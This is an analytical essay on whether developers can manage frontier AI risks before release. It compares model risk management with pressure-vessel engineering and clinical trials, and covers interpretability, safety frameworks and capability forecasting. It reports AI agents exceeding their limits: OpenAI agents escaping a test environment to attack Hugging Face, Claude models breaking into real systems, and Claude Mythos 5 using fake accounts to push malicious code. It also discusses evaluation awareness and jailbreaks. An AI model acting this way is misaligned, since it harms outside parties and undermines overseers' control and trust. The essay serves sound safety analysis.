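# Managing the Risks of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and How Well Developers Understand Them

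## Risk management before release and how frontier models are made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models and decide when to release them for use outside the company. Governments and the public expect developers to find and reduce a model's risks before release. Developers admit, however, that they do not fully understand how their models work internally, and one could argue that nobody can therefore manage the risks in advance. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how models are made and what risk management ordinarily involves.

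### How a frontier model comes about

A developer begins with design choices: how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, how much computing power to spend. Almost all current models are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. The input, say a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the sum. In simplified form:

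a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. The result, a, is an activation, which passes to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and question, while the model computes new activations for each input. Engineers write the procedure that sets a large model's many billions of weights, but they do not choose the weights themselves.

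The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on which more than 100 experts advised, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, removing duplicates and some harmful material. They then pre-train the model, which for a language model means training it to predict the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is better at continuing a text than at following an instruction.

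Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to outputs that score well. The score may come from human judgements of which answer is better or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers spend much of that before they have a finished model to test.

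Many recent models also learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A model with one listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, identified two as poor fits, and answered "coffee beans". Anyone can read a chain of thought, unlike activations, but it is an output of the network, not the computation itself.

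Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as input and output filters, web search, and tools for acting on a computer. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. The developer's own staff may use the system first, which is called internal use. Outside release follows, either through the developer's servers or as weights that anyone can download, and updates continue afterwards. "Before release" therefore covers a long period in which what is being developed changes. At the start there is only a plan. Pre-training produces a model whose behaviour will change in post-training, and the system that people will use exists only near the end.

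### The risk management cycle

Engineers had settled habits for managing risk long before AI, and two international documents record them. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known by its number, ISO 31000, offers guidelines for any organisation facing any kind of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, concerns products and systems that can injure people or damage property and the environment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their sequence of steps mainly from the first document and their safety content from the second. Their cycle has five stages:

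1. Planning: state what the product is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable.
2. Identification: find the sources of possible harm and the events that could set them off.
3. Analysis: estimate how likely each harm is and how severe.
4. Evaluation: compare the estimate with the criteria from the planning stage.
5. Mitigation: reduce any risk that is too high, then estimate again.

(AI developers use "evaluation" for a test of a model. In this scheme such a test belongs to analysis.)

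Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. People often calculate risk as likelihood times severity. By that measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million equals a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 billion, since the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, though a regulator may well treat the two differently. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level that a society accepts in a given context, and safety as freedom from risk above that level. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, and it protects people from recognised hazards but not necessarily from those nobody has recognised.

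### A pressure vessel in the cycle

When planning a steel tank to hold chlorine under pressure at a water treatment plant, the manufacturer writes down the fluid, the highest allowable pressure, the temperature range and the expected life. Under the EU's Pressure Equipment Directive (2014), the manufacturer must also consider other conditions it can reasonably foresee, including misuse. A chlorine tank can be used in only a few ways, so the list of conditions is manageable.

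Identification means going through the loads that could break the tank: internal pressure, heat, the weight of the contents, wind, earthquakes, corrosion, metal fatigue. Analysis can then begin on paper. For a thin-walled cylinder the stress in the wall is

σ = pr/t

where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the wall thickness. If the pressure is 2 megapascals (about 20 times that of the atmosphere), the radius 0.75 metres and the permitted stress 150 megapascals, the wall must be at least 10 millimetres thick, plus an allowance for corrosion. The permitted stress comes from documented data on the steel, reduced by a safety factor to cover what the engineer does not know exactly. All of this happens before anyone cuts metal, and it is what risk management at the design stage looks like when it goes well.

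Analysts estimate how likely a tank is to fail from records of other tanks. British safety inspectors use *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), by CEMHD5, a division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It gives a catastrophic failure rate for pressure vessels of two to six per million vessel-years, and normally two if the tank meets the relevant standard. Ten such tanks over 30 years make 300 vessel-years, so the chance that one of them bursts is about 0.0006, or one in 1,700. Rates like this are based on long records. One survey of British tanks for liquefied petroleum gas covered 280,000 vessel-years without a catastrophic failure.

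Mature risk management tolerates a good deal of ignorance, provided that someone has put bounds on it. The failure rates for pressure vessels, for example, are less precise than they look. CEMHD5 also lists estimates from other sources, and they differ widely. One is 2.7 failures per 100 million vessel-years, for tanks of liquefied petroleum gas, and another is 5.1 per 100,000, for pressure vessels in general. Its own generic rates date from the early 1980s. HSE's *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries* also raises the possibility that some vessels in Great Britain face pressures above what current codes allow, because of errors in the original design or for other reasons.

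If the estimated risk exceeds the tolerable level, Guide 51 has the designer first change the product itself, for example by thickening the wall, then add protective devices such as a relief valve, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. This order puts the more reliable remedies first, since valves can fail and people ignore labels. Before sale, the manufacturer normally tests the vessel by filling it with water and pressurising it beyond its working limit.

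Two provisions of the EU directive concern how much one must know about the inside of a product. If a pressure vessel's continued safety depends on its internal condition, there must be a way to determine that condition, such as an opening for an inspector to enter. Other means are allowed if the vessel is too small or if opening it would cause damage. As a general rule, the design must also rest on calculations that explain why the vessel will hold. Tests alone suffice only for smaller vessels, where a failure would release little energy, for instance when the allowable pressure in bar multiplied by the volume in litres is below 6,000. A 200-litre vessel at 20 bar falls below this limit, but a 1,000-litre vessel at the same pressure exceeds it.

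### A frontier model in the cycle

Risk management is difficult from the planning stage because a frontier model has no fixed intended use. The same model can draft a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or advise a sixteen-year-old in distress. Under Guide 51, designers should consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, which for a general-purpose model covers much of what people do. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature and report that most organisations do not work through misuse scenarios systematically. Other companies then adapt the model and build it into their own products, so it is also unclear where one firm's responsibility ends.

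Planning should also include deciding how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers' safety frameworks have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds describe a hazard but leave out most of the other factors that determine how likely anyone is to come to harm, including who has access, what else an attacker would need and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Some developers judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model, so the total risk can grow even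 when each addition looks small.

Identifying risks is harder because the usual methods start from a system's parts or its design intent. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers break a system into its elements and ask how each can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open or shut. In a hazard and operability study, they take each quantity in the design, such as flow or temperature, and ask what happens if there is more of it, less, or none. A model also has parts, but training set its weights, and no engineer gave each weight a specific function that it could fail to perform. No catalogue lists failure rates for weights. Ziosi and colleagues say that frontier systems strain techniques that engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems, though some researchers have begun to adapt methods from aerospace and nuclear safety. Records of past incidents are of limited help because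 most reports are voluntary and favour incidents that drew public attention.

To analyse risk, developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, and the results depend on the test conditions. The same model may fail a task under one prompt and complete it under another, or with more attempts, more computing time or better tools. If testers use weaker tools than later users will have, they will underestimate what the model can do for those users. Developers must also estimate how likely a capability is to lead to harm, but they do not yet have a record comparable to the 280,000 vessel-years of data on pressure vessels. Attempts to estimate this likelihood include one group's nine cybersecurity risk models. Each splits an attack scenario into steps, estimates how often the steps succeed without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much AI changes those success rates. Ziosi and colleagues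 describe such work as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

When evaluating results, developers apply their thresholds in different ways, often without the safety margin that a vessel designer would routinely add. They also have no agreed way to combine different kinds of risk, such as a cyberattack and the slow erosion of trust, into one judgement about the model. Decisions about internal use are the least visible, even though the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

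Developers can follow the order of mitigations in Guide 51 only loosely. The closest equivalent to inherently safe design is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can keep a model from learning complex scientific knowledge but works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Refusal training, filters and monitoring come next, and few of these have a long track record. In one public competition in 2025, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

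Developers of frontier models have some advantages that makers of pressure vessels lack. They can run the same model thousands of times without wearing it out, record every weight and activation, and change or withdraw the model after release as long as the weights stay on their own servers. But they can record weights and activations without understanding what they mean.

Ziosi and colleagues sort 39 open problems into three kinds. About a fifth reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, for example on how to remove a harmful ability from a trained model so that it does not come back. Nearly half arise because the model or current practice does not fit established frameworks, as when developers use capability thresholds in place of likelihood and severity. About a third are shortcomings of implementation, where the principle is agreed and fits the standards but organisations apply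 it unevenly or not at all, as with listing foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues regard the list as illustrative, and the count does not measure how hard each problem is. Still, developers, regulators and standards bodies could largely address the implementation problems by doing more consistently what they already accept in principle, so ignorance of how models work does not explain the whole difficulty.

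Two separate questions remain. The first is whether a developer can carry out this cycle for a frontier model well enough to decide whether to release it. The second is whether the cycle requires knowledge of the model's internals (its weights and activations), or whether tests of behaviour and safeguards around the model are enough, as tests alone are for a small pressure vessel.

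## What understanding a model means and why it matters for predicting harm

Developers can mean different things when they say they do not understand their models. Anthropic's interpretability researchers write of AI models on their website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of a forthcoming model that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's researchers mean the computation inside a model, while Altman means its effects on the world, and someone could understand either without the other.

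A developer may know, or fail to know, five things about a model:

1. how the developer built it
2. how well it will score on average
3. what it will do in a particular new situation
4. which internal computation produces a given behaviour
5. why it behaved as it did on some past occasion

### What developers know

Developers know almost everything about how they built a model, because they choose the architecture, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing about the training process is hidden, which is true of few other things that scientists study. The paper says a theory is hard to develop because the architecture, data and training rule interact in complex ways that nobody can easily follow. A developer can therefore know every detail of how a model was built and still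 not know what effect any one of those details will have.

Average scores are more predictable than one might expect. A large network has enough weights to memorise random noise, and textbooks used to warn that a model which fits its training data perfectly will usually do badly on new data. Large networks often do well anyway. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is less puzzling than people make out. Among the many solutions that fit the data, networks tend towards simple ones, and decades-old theory covers that case. If each error counts between 0 and 1, one of the bounds that Wilson discusses comes to

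average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the compressed size of the trained model in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose a small model compresses to 10,000 bits after training on a million examples, and δ is 5%. The added term is then about 0.06, so a model that errs on 2% of its training examples should err on at most 8% of new ones. Researchers have obtained informative bounds of this general type for models with billions of weights.

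The bound does not identify the errors or measure how bad they are, and it applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the old. Simon and colleagues likewise describe the emerging theory as favouring accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. This seriously limits its use in risk management, because an assistant that gives one disastrous answer in a million has an almost perfect average score.

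Developers know least about what a model will do in situations unlike those in its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "we do not have a satisfactory theory" of generalisation, which is how learned behaviour carries over to such situations. One of his examples is an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) were supposed to be working on a coding benchmark and instead attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but ignored other boundaries, even though OpenAI had taught them values in other settings that ruled out such an attack. OpenAI had no theory it could have used to predict which of those lessons would carry over.

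Knowing a model's general tendencies does not fill this gap. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic partly blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. So it knew of the tendencies but did not foresee these break-ins.

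Researchers can sometimes find the internal computation behind a behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced most of the drop to a single pattern of activations associated with refusal, which kept parts of the network from using the correct answer. Suppressing that pattern raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour, but it explains only one narrow behaviour. Anthropic had earlier identified more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model and thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

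Developers can sometimes explain a model's past behaviour without looking inside it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Months later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses. They then compared training outputs with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the score meant to encourage nerdiness tended to favour the outputs with creatures.

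OpenAI had unknowingly been rewarding mentions of goblins. It gave the reward only for responses with the Nerdy personality, but mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without it. Staff worked this out from usage records and reward scores, without needing to know which weights produce the mentions. But GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often. Goblins were also an easy case because the mentions were frequent, harmless and easy to find by keyword search, which may not work for a rare and serious lapse.

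### How deep the ignorance goes

Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" because a model is mostly the product of one simple optimisation step, repeated many times with enormous computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but this doesn't give them a full description of how the whole works. OpenAI makes predictions about its large training runs, but Pachocki regards the runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He adds that results become harder to interpret as models become more capable, partly because training improves easily measured skills faster than others.

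Pachocki also acknowledges weaknesses in the two main ways of training a model to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. They can also build on good examples in the text the model first learned from, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks a theory of generalisation is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he considers being able to check by observation whether such training has worked arguably more important than the training methods. The main method OpenAI is counting on for these checks, reading models' chains of thought, is becoming less reliable.

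Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar admission in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. A character in a video game speaks a line because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses one word over another. Amodei concluded that developers who cannot understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. The same lack of understanding makes it hard to prove that a danger exists. Amodei wrote at the time that no unexpected behaviour had risen to a major level of concern. By September 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training because of the attack on Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

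As a remedy, Amodei proposed looking inside models with something like an MRI scan that would probably catch a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the company's interpretability team has since moved from trying to explain models fully to more immediate uses, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

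Some researchers think our ignorance of models is overstated. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence and that networks are far easier to understand than almost anyone believed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and that 2–4% were not yet understood. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its positive and negative outputs count as separate poles. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether its findings apply to those companies'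 unpublished architectures.

Even if these optimists are right, their claims are mostly about kinds of knowledge other than the kind needed to predict harm. Wilson's bounds concern average error, and Wilson grants that networks are in many ways not well understood. Cammarata's audit examines what individual parts do. A developer could have a correct label for every neuron and still not know what millions of them will do together when an agent meets a new obstacle. Simon and colleagues are confident that a theory is coming, but they call present understanding "primitive".

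### From ignorance to infeasibility

The case that developers cannot manage a frontier model's risks in advance runs as follows:

1. To manage a risk before release, a developer must put bounds on the likelihood and severity of the harm beforehand.
2. Such a bound must rest either on knowing how the model produces its behaviour or on tests that resemble real use.
3. Developers do not know how their models produce their behaviour.
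4. They do not have tests that resemble real use.
5. Therefore they cannot manage the risk before release.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is weaker than it seems, because a loose bound is enough to satisfy it. Published failure rates for pressure vessels differ widely, but inspectors still find them useful.

I would accept premise 3 on either of two readings of "knowing how." The stricter reading requires a complete account of how a model works, which developers lack. But engineers don't have a complete account of a steel tank either, and they need only a formula relating pressure, radius and wall thickness, along with a safety factor. The fairer reading therefore requires only that developers know enough about the mechanism to say what a model will not do. They don't know enough to say this about a frontier model in unfamiliar situations.

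Medicine is a good test of premise 2, because regulators often approve drugs that nobody fully understands. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how it works. Doctors knew from trials that it helped. They also knew that the effective dose was close to the poisonous one, so they monitored the level in patients' blood. This example is consistent with premise 2, which accepts tests as an alternative to knowledge of the mechanism. It also shows that premise 3 alone is not enough to conclude that nobody can manage the risk of a model, because that depends on how good the tests are as well as on whether developers know how the model works.

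### What makes a clinical trial informative

A drug trial can put an upper limit on the rate of a harm even if no patient in the trial suffers it. If each patient independently has probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

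A developer can do much better than 3,000. If a model completes a million test runs without a failure, the same formula gives a failure rate below three in a million. At 100 million requests a day, that would still allow 300 failures daily. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the test cases are a random sample of later cases.

A drug trial can miss harms when its patients differ from the people who later take the drug. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, went on sale in Britain in 1980 as Opren after trials that had included few old people, whose bodies clear it more slowly. Many old people then took it, and regulators suspended its licence in 1982 after receiving reports of dozens of deaths. Still, trial patients and later patients have much the same organs, and a regulator approves a drug for a named condition at a stated dose. Even when researchers don't know how a drug works,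 they can learn from animal studies and chemistry which organs to watch.

Unlike a drug, a frontier model is not intended for a named condition at a stated dose. Its developer can learn about ordinary use from what people ask its current models, as OpenAI did when it searched for mentions of goblins. However, a more capable model attracts new uses, and Pachocki notes that models increasingly have to deal with other companies' AIs in fast-changing environments.

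Some users also try to make the model fail. They constantly search for "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into giving forbidden help, whereas hardly any patient searches for the circumstances in which a medicine does the most damage. Amodei writes that nobody can know a jailbreak exists until someone finds it. Once someone has found one, thousands of others can copy it. These failures are neither random nor independent, so the 3/n rule no longer applies.

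A drug trial is also informative because the drug's chemistry does not change when it is tested. The people involved do react to being in a trial, so researchers give some patients a placebo and conceal who has received what. An AI model may itself react to being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not its output mentions the test.

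*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into readable text. In some tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written this. Other methods supported the finding. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, but the recognition makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret.

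A dispute from October 2026 shows that predicting harm can depend on knowing why a model behaves as it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real use to some extent, but one that came from noticing the test may not carry over at all.

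Premise 4 obscures the fact that these conditions fail to varying degrees. Tests can resemble everyday use by honest people quite closely, and they may support a usable bound on frequent, minor harms. They are much weaker evidence about the risks for which people most want assurance before release: rare disasters, determined attackers, and any behaviour a model might suppress when it recognises a test.

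### Bounding harm from outside

Premise 2 also leaves out a third basis for a bound, which is control over the conditions of use. In the late 1940s, Americans on low-salt diets used as much lithium chloride as they liked in place of table salt. Several died, and the product came off the market in 1949. In 1970, regulators approved a lithium medicine, given in measured doses with blood tests. These limits on its use, rather than an explanation of how it worked, made lithium acceptable.

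A developer can set such limits by denying a model internet access, restricting who may use it, or having separate software block certain actions. The developer can then limit some harms without predicting what the model will try to do, but only if the model can't get around these restrictions. OpenAI's agents were in a testing environment before they attacked Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that they broke out of it.

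## What can be anticipated before a model is trained

A developer can do a good deal of risk management before it has a model to test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of this work should happen before the final training run, partly because some safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of the weights, take a long time to build. The other reason it gives is that a company far from a release deadline feels less pressure to compromise on safety than one about to miss it.

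### Thresholds in pairs

The framework starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, this is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, over a given period. If severity is hard to measure in money or deaths, the developer can instead limit the probability of a specific event, for instance to no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. Because no regulator did this for AI when the paper was written, Campos and colleagues ask developers to choose a tolerance openly and justify it.

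A developer can't measure a risk tolerance directly, so it translates the tolerance into indicators it can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a test of what the model can do. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they reach it.

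Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional example about cyberattacks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain "security level 3". Security levels grade how well a company protects its model's weights against different kinds of thieves. In the example, this pair of thresholds keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

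Some invented numbers show how the pair works. Suppose criminals can do that much damage only by stealing the weights, and experts think that a stolen model with a score of 60% would lead to it with a probability of 20% within the year. The developer then stays within its tolerance if the yearly chance of theft is no more than 5%:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Now suppose the model scores 80%, and experts put the chance of damage after a theft at 50%. The developer must then keep the chance of theft at or below 2%. Choosing any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice they can mainly vary how capable they let the model become.

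The 20% is the hardest number to obtain. Campos and colleagues would derive it from risk models that break an attack into steps, combined with structured surveys of experts. A survey might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would form a benchmark whose scores could be related to harm. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capability and risk are still difficult to establish. Their example also covers only one route to harm. Protecting the weights does not stop a paying customer from persuading the model to help with an attack, so the developer would need another pair of thresholds for that.

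Still, a developer can write the scenarios, question the experts, set the thresholds and start on the security without the model. The two jobs that have to wait for training are measuring the indicators and open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long inputs. A risk model might include the assumption that an AI model can help with a biological weapon only if it learned the relevant facts in training. An AI model that can read many papers supplied with the question would make that assumption false.

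The approach also has a limit that better planning would not remove. Once a model is capable enough to cause serious harm, the developer can no longer rely on low scores on capability tests to show that it is safe, and needs positive evidence that the model won't cause that harm. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that gave strong evidence of this for a large language model.

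### What developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 safety frameworks published by developers with this ideal, scoring each on 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues. In the table below, "Risk analysis" covers tolerances, indicators and the links between them. The last row gives the score of an imaginary framework that copied the best provision any company had on each criterion.

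| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best of all combined | 54% | 39% |

These scores need careful reading because both papers come from SaferAI, which graded companies against its own ideal and had helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is aspirational and that low scores are natural in a young field. They graded what companies wrote, which can be better or worse than what companies do. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced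 the version of its framework that they had assessed.

None of the 12 companies states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it is unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the companies score 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up its own development, which is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scores above 10% for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Google DeepMind comes closest to the cyber example because it matches levels of capability with levels of security and explains why, but it scores only 50% for showing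 that these pairings would keep risk within a tolerance.

Raising the score from 18% to 54% would require no new science, since some company has already written each of the provisions. But the combined score is 75% for governance and only 39% for risk analysis. An AI company can copy a board risk committee from a bank, but there is no existing estimate it can copy of how many dollars of damage a given hacking score implies.

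### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

A company that wants its safeguards ready in time has to know roughly which thresholds its next model will cross. Developers can forecast pretraining loss better than any other quantity. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.5, the loss on the word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The model's loss on a long text is the average loss over all its tokens (words or pieces of words).

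Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models, a pattern that Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law. For computing power C, one can write it as

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the training run, since no model can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates L₀, a and b from small runs. If, for illustration, these are 1.5, 1 and 0.1, and C is measured in multiples of the smallest run, then runs of size 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 2.50, 2.29 and 2.13. Extending the curve gives a predicted loss of 1.90 for a run of size 10,000, a hundred times as large as any the developer has trained.

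This forecast is impressive, but it does not identify a hazard. In the example, a fall in loss from 2.13 to 1.90 means the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 12% to 15%. Loss is an average that covers spelling and football results as well as virology and software flaws, so a slight improvement on all text could produce the same figure as a large improvement on the small fraction that concerns hacking.

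A model can also become far more capable after pre-training without any change in its loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Tracking loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress over that period. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

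Loss may still be useful as a warning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) broadly favour limits on loss but warn that companies could game them. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text. In the framework above, loss is a risk indicator that developers can forecast well but can't yet connect to any particular scenario of harm.

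Tests of dangerous tasks, by contrast, measure something closer to the harm, but their results are harder to forecast, partly because smooth improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden jump in the final result. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the attack with probability p⁵⁰. At 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99%, about 61%. An observer who counted only completed attacks would see a large jump, although the error rate per step fell only from 5% to 1%.

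A forecast has to be very precise to be useful here. If the threshold is 60% success on this attack, a developer who expects 98% accuracy per step will predict a success rate of 36% and conclude that the extra security can wait. If accuracy turns out to be 99%, the model will cross the threshold before the extra security is in place. Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because they can correct mistakes and because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. But the example suggests that developers should measure accuracy on the steps as well as the final result, and set thresholds some way below the level that worries them. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

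Another weakness of scaling laws is that each curve describes one way of training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the datasets and model designs that researchers published between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. A twelvefold gain would be slightly larger than the step from one run to the next in the example above, and would require no additional chips. Small experiments may also underestimate a new method. According to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), many innovations bring little benefit or even do harm in small runs, but become more valuable as runs grow.

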